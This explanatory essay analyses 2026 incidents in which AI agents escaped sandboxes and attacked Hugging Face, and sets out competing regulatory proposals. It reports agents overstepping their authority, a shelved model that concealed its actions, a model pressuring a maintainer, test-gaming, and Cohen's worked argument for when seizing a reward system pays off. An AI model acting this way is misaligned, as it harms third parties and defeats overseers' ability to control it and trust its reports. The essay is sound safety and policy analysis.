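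Many security experts and journalists think this account emphasises the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 64-day series of operational failures. They reject both "rogue" and "misaligned" because a company can use these words to present its managers' decisions as the surprising behaviour of a machine. They also see no evidence that the agents were beyond human control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what its builders had set it up to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and barely enforced the rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They ask why the panel treated this as a new kind of risk from AI agents instead of a familiar failure of secure design. Techdirt objects to the word "rogue", which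 it calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

Computer security professionals tend to agree that security is the place to start. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". Dinaburg would begin with security partly because alignment looks to him much harder to work on.

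OpenAI's own findings strongly support this reading. It ran these tests without several protections that it uses for customers. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also calculates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

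### What poor security doesn't explain

Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on to attack another company. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. Others had the same opportunity and refused, so opportunity alone didn't determine what an agent did. The probing had also become more common during training, well before the July tests.

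Tucker and colleagues warn against reading such text as evidence of a mind. They argue that a model writes what is plausible given its training and input, so nobody should infer that an agent knew it was doing wrong. The warning is reasonable, and any written reasoning may misrepresent the process that produced it. But misalignment, as engineers use the term, doesn't require an agent to know it is doing wrong. OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and interfered with other companies, which OpenAI didn't intend.

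Both companies with known incidents of this kind have moved towards explaining them as alignment failures. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Hall describes a similar change at Anthropic. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and called them failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning. Critics can reply that this explanation suits the companies best, since it makes their products sound powerful and their managers less responsible.

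The two readings disagree more about responsibility than about what happened. A company can both train a model badly and guard it badly, and both result from decisions people made. Nguyen and colleagues are right that investigators should ask who reduced the safeguards and who restarted the tests. But the model's tendencies still matter, because they determine how good the safeguards have to be.

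Suppose that without the customer protections, half of all agents would try to compromise other systems, and that with them only one in 200 would. Among 1,200 agents, about six would still try. The chance that none would is 0.995 to the power of 1,200, or about 0.2%. If the agents can share what they learn, one successful attempt may be enough for all of them. Safer instructions would make this much less likely to escalate, but a company that runs thousands of agents at a time also needs isolation that can contain the few that try.

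### Better locks or different training

People who see the incident as a security failure want developers to isolate tests properly, monitor them and give someone clear authority to stop them. They also want companies to pay for the damage. Tucker and colleagues argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already reason enough to act and doesn't depend on disputed predictions of catastrophe. The panel thinks liability is harder to apply to advanced AI because it raises questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. Those difficulties seem manageable in this case because OpenAI has traced the break-in to its own agents, its staff had earlier warnings, and the known damage is limited. In a much larger incident, however, a lawsuit couldn't recover losses beyond what the company could pay.

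A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the incident. They will need their own evidence because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, almost everything the public knows comes from a few documents by the companies, METR and Redwood Research. The outside investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

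Those who emphasise alignment want developers to change what training rewards. OpenAI is building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their original task even after they find exposed credentials. It can't yet know whether these lessons will carry over to situations outside the exercises.

OpenAI is trying both remedies. It has built more isolated sandboxes and now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the rule that seems to have applied in June, when the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its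 largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

A half-hour limit would probably have been fast enough in July, when about a day passed between the agents finding the login details and running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. It may not be fast enough for long. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that a large, motivated collective of agents will find a way in eventually, and existing defences assume human attackers, who have to sleep. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

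### Why stopping these agents proves little

The panel cautions that halting this activity doesn't show that people could control more capable agents. The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July agents clearly escaped constraint for a while, but people could stop them. The incident therefore falls well short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

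Luck played a part. The agents crashed a service that staff depended on, left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could read them, and often described their plans plainly in their reasoning. They also got in each other's way. More capable agents might make fewer such mistakes, and OpenAI's own research suggests they may need to write down less of their reasoning. The panel is particularly worried that agents may come to understand their safeguards well enough to plan around them.

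The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur, and it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. Tucker and colleagues object that this apparently neutral position still directs attention to a contested risk. But the panel's caution is modest, and the security experts' own argument supports it. If ordinary defences eventually stopped these agents, that success is weak evidence that people could control agents those defences would miss.

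### The model that OpenAI didn't release

A company can also decide that a finished model isn't fit for release. Most leading developers have published frameworks that tie such decisions to test results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the level called High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

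These levels describe what a model can do, but OpenAI cited how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved when it shelved the model in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. It had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, from October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

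Exceeding authority and concealing it are worse together because a user can't correct a problem she doesn't know about. An office manager, for example, can usually reverse an unauthorised payment if the agent reports it. Suppose the older model exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and conceals this in a quarter of those cases. The user then has a hidden problem in one task in 200. If both rates double, hidden problems become four times as common, occurring in one task in 50.

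OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is some evidence that alignment tests can affect a release even when the result is inconvenient. A failure is also more informative than a pass, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. But a comparison with the previous model sets only a relative standard, which isn't enough if that model was already too dangerous for some uses.

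Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that such decisions should not be left to any private company. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have accepted a lower score. A competitor with the same results might have released the model. The decision also did not delay the rest of the series for long, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

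### A shelved model still exists

Refusing to release a model keeps it from customers, but the developer's own staff might still use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. OpenAI went much further than cancelling a release with the prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident, locking it away so that even its researchers couldn't use it.

Internal use has some advantages. The developer knows who is using the model, can record everything it does and can switch off every copy. Members of the public can't use it to plan an attack. But an agent inside the company may have access to the developer's source code, its training systems and the weights of other models. And until this incident, OpenAI's internal tests lacked protections that its customers had.

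Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research had examined these risks a year earlier, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They were particularly concerned about companies that use AI to automate AI research. Each model could help build a better one, and progress might speed up where neither the public nor the government could see it. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successors or weaken the safeguards around them. Stix and colleagues also warned that, even without misaligned AI, a company with far better systems than anyone else could gain a great deal of economic and political power before others noticed.

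They proposed that developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use. A company would decide in advance which staff and AI systems may use a new model and for what purposes, monitor that use, and share key information with governments. Other industries already apply safety rules to internal work. For example, a laboratory that works with a dangerous virus has to follow them even if it never sells anything.

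By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that the problem Stix and colleagues had expected was already happening. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

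OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The report is based on what insiders believe, so it can't establish how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic conceded the main point about internal use, and the Hugging Face incident supports it, since the prototype did its damage when it had no customers.

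OpenAI has closed part of this gap by requiring monitoring of Astra models during training, testing, and every internal use in which they have access to tools. Whether that is enough depends on what the monitors can detect. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, even as companies have rushed to lock their systems down. A stronger sandbox will contain an agent that tries to escape, but it does much less about an agent whose job already gives it access to the company's code and whose changes look like ordinary work.

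## Two proposals: forbid agents that cannot be tested, or govern their use

OpenAI learned what its agents would do with a way out of their sandboxes only because the agents found one. Two years earlier, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that nobody should build an agent so capable that the only real way to test it is to give it a chance to escape, and they asked governments to forbid such agents. Michael Cohen is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

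The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think bans of this kind would probably make AI more dangerous. They believe people can keep control of AI with measures like those already used for other technologies.

### Why a long-term planner might remove its overseers

The article and a podcast interview that Cohen gave Jakub Kraus in September 2024 together make this argument:

1. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm built to make plans. It ranks one plan above another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period.
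2. Such an agent can have a reason to remove human control. If developers tell it to maximise its reward but may withhold the reward, it can earn more by taking them out of the loop.
3. An agent that plans far better than people may find a way to do this.
4. Tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in advance.
5. Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would decline to.

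Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point of reward a day and averages 0.7 while people are in charge. It could try to seize the computer that issues the rewards. The attempt takes 20 days, during which it earns nothing, and if it fails, people shut it down for good. Over 30 days, obeying earns 21 points and a successful takeover only 10. Over 1,000 days, obeying earns 700 and a successful takeover 980, so the attempt has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is above about 71%. The agent would obey on every short job, and on long ones too while it was weak, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do once stronger.

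Cohen had worked out the second premise more carefully in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper covers agents that form theories about the world at least as well as people do, look for information when doing so is worthwhile, and can experiment with their own reward signal without giving up much. The agents must also consider it possible that tampering with this signal would benefit them. Cohen doesn't claim that developers will inevitably build such agents.

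One of Cohen's own designs, Boxed Myopic AI, avoids the problem by shortening the agent's time horizon. The agent talks to one person in a sealed room and seeks to maximize only the reward it earns before the door opens. Influencing the outside world can't increase that reward, because the episode ends before any information can leave the room. Cohen accepts that a closed-off agent would be inconvenient for some businesses.

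### The testing dilemma

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a fellow, raises the problem of how testers could discover that a system would get around human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. A test with a real opportunity could itself cause the disaster, but a capable agent may notice that an opportunity is fake, and it has every reason to behave until people release it.

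The value of a pass depends on how often a dangerous agent recognises a test. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being dangerous, safe agents always pass, and dangerous agents pass only when they recognise the test.

| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises each test | Chance that the agent is dangerous after 1 pass | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 18% | 3% |
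| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Running more tests helps only if the agent sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. Cohen warns that a method for tricking agents could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail on the first agent that recognises the trick.

Cohen also doubts that weaker AI overseers would help. If they are reward maximisers too, the strongest agent can seize the reward system and set every overseer's reward to the maximum. The overseers only have to do nothing for this to work, so they need no elaborate conspiracy.

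### Controls on production

Most of the rules described so far apply once a system is in use. Cohen and colleagues would add mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that developers couldn't legally build some agents. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate what computation and training could produce them, and forbid long-term planning agents above that level. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a good imitation of a person shouldn't pursue goals much better than the person does. To extend these rules to other countries, governments would need verifiable treaties or limits on access to hardware.

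Cohen concedes that such a ban would stop some harmless systems, and is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary soon. Computation is also a crude measure. In the interview, Cohen suggested a limit of 10 to the "20 something" operations and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something".

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) objects that modern agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they use after training, which a limit on training would not cover. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, regulators could allow T actions.

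This rule is easier to check because an agent's actions are easier to count than its abilities. But with a limit of 1,000 actions, a job that takes a million would require a thousand approvals, and the people giving them would probably stop reading the requests. The safe record might also be misleading because, as Osogami notes, an agent could act harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance.

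### A scientist instead of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors instead propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the available data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty.

One use for it is as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

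P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose the office agent is about to change a supplier's bank details. Three theories fit the supplier's emails, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If they are true, the change has a 0.1%, 1% and 30% chance, respectively, of causing a loss. Weighting each risk by the probability of its theory gives an overall risk of 0.07% + 0.2% + 3%, or about 3.3%. If the firm blocks any action with a risk above 1%, the guardrail would stop the change. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

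The obvious drawback of a Scientist AI is that it doesn't do tasks such as paying invoices. Somebody must still do them, and a company whose rivals sell agents will be tempted to sell one too. Considering many theories also takes more computation than using one, and no computer could consider every possible theory, so the estimate would be approximate. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action.

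In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the distinction between reinforcement learning agents and a Scientist AI breaks down at high levels of ability. A reply on the same page treated danger as a matter of degree, with training being riskier when it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over a long period and gives the system rapid feedback. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be near the dangerous end of that scale. This view is easier to defend than a strict division between agents and non-agents, but it gives regulators no clear threshold.

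### Do real models fit the premises?

In 2024, Cohen called language models weak reinforcement learners, because most of their strength came from imitating human text. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined the effect of more reinforcement learning. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. For example, a model might learn that graders like long reports and users like short ones. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

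This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards whatever earns reward, as the second premise requires. However, it comes from a single run, and developers normally add safety training. A model that writes what its grader likes may also not plan beyond the current answer, so it needn't be a long-term planner in Cohen's sense.

Researchers have also measured whether models recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, was to come from a test rather than real use. For a random pair of one test and one example from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Today's models are far more capable,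 so they would probably score higher.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a task on purpose. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and the researchers showed that believing this made covert actions less common. The training may well have helped, but the 0.4% figure probably understates how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use.

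During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer, better at recognising the test, or both.

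Bengio and colleagues had already reported in July that such behaviour was "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". But Mythos 5 failed its test, as did the GPT-6.1 Astra model that OpenAI shelved, so tests can still catch some problems. The evidence supports a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which a pass becomes a less reliable sign of safety as models improve.

### AI as normal technology

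Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people and institutions decide how to use it, and that keeping control of it requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

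They expect AI to change society over decades. New methods can arrive suddenly, but somebody must turn them into products and organisations must learn to use them. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

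Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They argue that computers dominate chess because speed matters there, but that it doesn't matter in most jobs. They add that some questions involve too much chance for AI to answer them much better than skilled people do. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

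The forecasting prediction is now close to failing. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots had finished in a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had been ahead by 20 points per question. The bots have not beaten the professionals, but the gap closed in little more than a year, so it doesn't look like a natural limit.

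There are many ways to keep control if nobody has to restrain a vastly superior mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action wastes most of the benefit of automation and usually ends in rubber-stamping. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The office firm could connect its agent to one small account, hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it, and freeze everything if the daily total doubles.

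They would put the main defences where AI is used. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has limited value, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work regardless of who wrote the message. They also expect these defences to protect people from a misaligned AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements ruled it out. They also think organisations would notice a dangerous system early. In their example, nobody would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips when told to get some quickly. They regard deception as an engineering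 problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

They propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from failures. They reject attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one flaw would then affect everyone who relied on the same model. They admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they ask governments to be ready to change course.

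### Bryson on engineering and accountability

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, goes further. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she and Theodorou wrote that the legal and technical problems of control were fairly well understood and "amenable to engineering". They thought the real difficulty was finding the political will to hold people accountable for what they build.

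In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a talk she gave in June, Bryson (2026) defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility. She advises people to build systems that hold powerful organisations to account rather than trust them. Companies make AI and sometimes use it to obscure who is responsible. She treats keeping people at the centre as a design specification, like a car's braking distance. For the office agent, this would mean recording who chose the model, who tested each update and who gave the agent access to the bank.

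Bryson calls language models "by no means autonomous" because each is a product of human text and a company's engineering. Her slides also report a pilot study in which people who were shown how a robot selected its actions understood it better and saw it as less autonomous. According to a University of Sydney article, a security failure such as the Hugging Face break-in can sound like an awakening because AI systems talk like people.

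In *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, Bryson (2026) extends her argument to the military. According to the Hertie School (2026), the chapter also discusses recent apparent failures of control and concludes that people must write and safeguard the rules.

Accountability gives companies a strong reason to engineer carefully, and it doesn't depend on what goes on inside a model. But it doesn't show engineers how to make an agent safe. If Cohen is right that nobody knows how to do this for some agents, a company could keep perfect records of how it built one and still be unable to stop it. Bryson could reply that the company should not have been allowed to sell such an agent, which would bring her close to Cohen's conclusion.

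### How each side answers the other

Cohen's argument directly challenges the claim that organisations will spot a dangerous agent in minor jobs before giving it important ones. They could catch a robot that isn't smart enough to hide its thefts, but an agent that understands why it is doing minor jobs would do them well. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens also argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI normal, and that control does need technical breakthroughs.

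Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a ban would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations publish how they train their models, costs keep falling, and criminals would ignore a licensing requirement. A ban would also leave only researchers at a few companies with the access that safety research requires. They also think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Cohen complains that many academics avoid the argument by calling it speculation, without saying which premise is wrong. That isn't fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explain why they doubt that AI systems will gain enough power to cause a catastrophe.

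The incidents of 2026 challenged both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to come mainly from deployment, yet OpenAI's agents attacked another company before any release. But Hugging Face caught the break-in with its own monitoring, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

In September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered what it called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. It accepted the label "loss-of-control" for events that many security experts regard as ordinary breaches. A year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between the authors' view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two positions are compatible because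 people can agree on how to respond to a breach without agreeing on where AI is heading.

### Four questions of fact

Much of the dispute depends on how fast AI will improve. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks AI that can do all remote work could arrive within a year, though it might not. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better methods still take time to spread through the economy. But AI companies can use their agents for research before any hospital or bank adopts them, so this delay offers little protection from what happens inside those companies.

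The two sides also disagree about whether people could undo the worst failures. Resilience depends on learning from mistakes, which works for bad payments and most software flaws. But Cohen expects an agent that has seized control to prevent anyone from taking it back. Even if only one serious failure in a hundred is irreversible, and failures are independent, a society that has had 69 serious failures has a 50% chance that at least one was irreversible.

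Evidence has accumulated fastest on whether agents act against oversight. Some do, in tests and in OpenAI's own systems. Nobody has shown that they do so to carry out a plan lasting months, which Cohen's argument requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be much weaker if researchers found an agent that had behaved well for a long time in order to gain access.

Finally, society may not adapt in time. The history of factories suggests that institutions eventually adapt, but can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this "pacing problem" and favour measures that help whatever happens, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Cohen would also agree to more transparency, but considers it an interim step.

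### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that combines parts of both approaches. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

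The power to block training would control production, as Cohen's proposal does, but an official would judge each case instead of banning a whole category. The assessments and inspections are closer to ordinary regulation, and they work only if evaluators can learn something useful. Inspectors inside a company can see training records and internal use, which would help when a model behaves well only in tests. OpenAI already has what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

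The waiting period is the most original part. If companies built a much stronger model every 180 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half, giving evaluators time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. But the wait would end on schedule whether or not they understood the model, whereas Cohen's ban would last until researchers had solved the problem. A company could also try to avoid the wait by arguing that its new model wasn't "much" stronger.

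Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, but one with $100 million spends half. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public in November, according to Mowshowitz, so Amodei had a financial interest in how investors and governments saw the company.

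In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the think tank Chatham House after Amodei's first call in September, Krasodomski (2026) wrote that Anthropic's warning deserves serious attention but shouldn't serve as an excuse to protect American companies or worsen the rivalry with China. A self-interested proposal can still be right, and lawmakers could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, paying evaluators from public funds and letting outside researchers study the results.

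### Gradual disempowerment

Both proposals aim mainly to stop AI systems from doing what people don't want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every system did its job. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI meets these needs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

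Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about 5% of its annual revenue. If AI takes over most work and that share falls to 6%, the same strike would cost 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. People could still vote, but the owners of AI systems would have more money to influence laws and public opinion, so voting might also protect citizens less.

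*Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes how sensible choices might lead people to lose control. A firm saves money by handing one more task to an agent, and a firm that refuses may lose customers to competitors. Eventually people still have formal authority but can no longer use it effectively. Fortunato compares the EU's AI Act, which assesses models one at a time, to the rules before the financial crisis, which assessed individual banks and missed the danger to the whole system. Liability law has a similar weakness because it is designed for cases with one actor, one action and one harm.

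Cohen's ban wouldn't prevent this, because it exempts systems that imitate people, and cheap imitations of office workers could replace many real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into jobs supervising AI, and think the errors of poorly controlled systems will discourage firms from delegating too much. That check weakens as the systems become more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality and concentrated power very seriously, and consider them more important than catastrophic misalignment, but think they are unlikely to threaten human existence.

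Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing most human work, and on voters failing to tax or redistribute the profits from AI while they still can. Neither is inevitable, and a slow decline leaves time to respond. But no single decision to delegate work to AI seems like the time to object. Governments could at least measure their dependence, for example by checking each year whether a tax office or a hospital could still run for a week without its agents.
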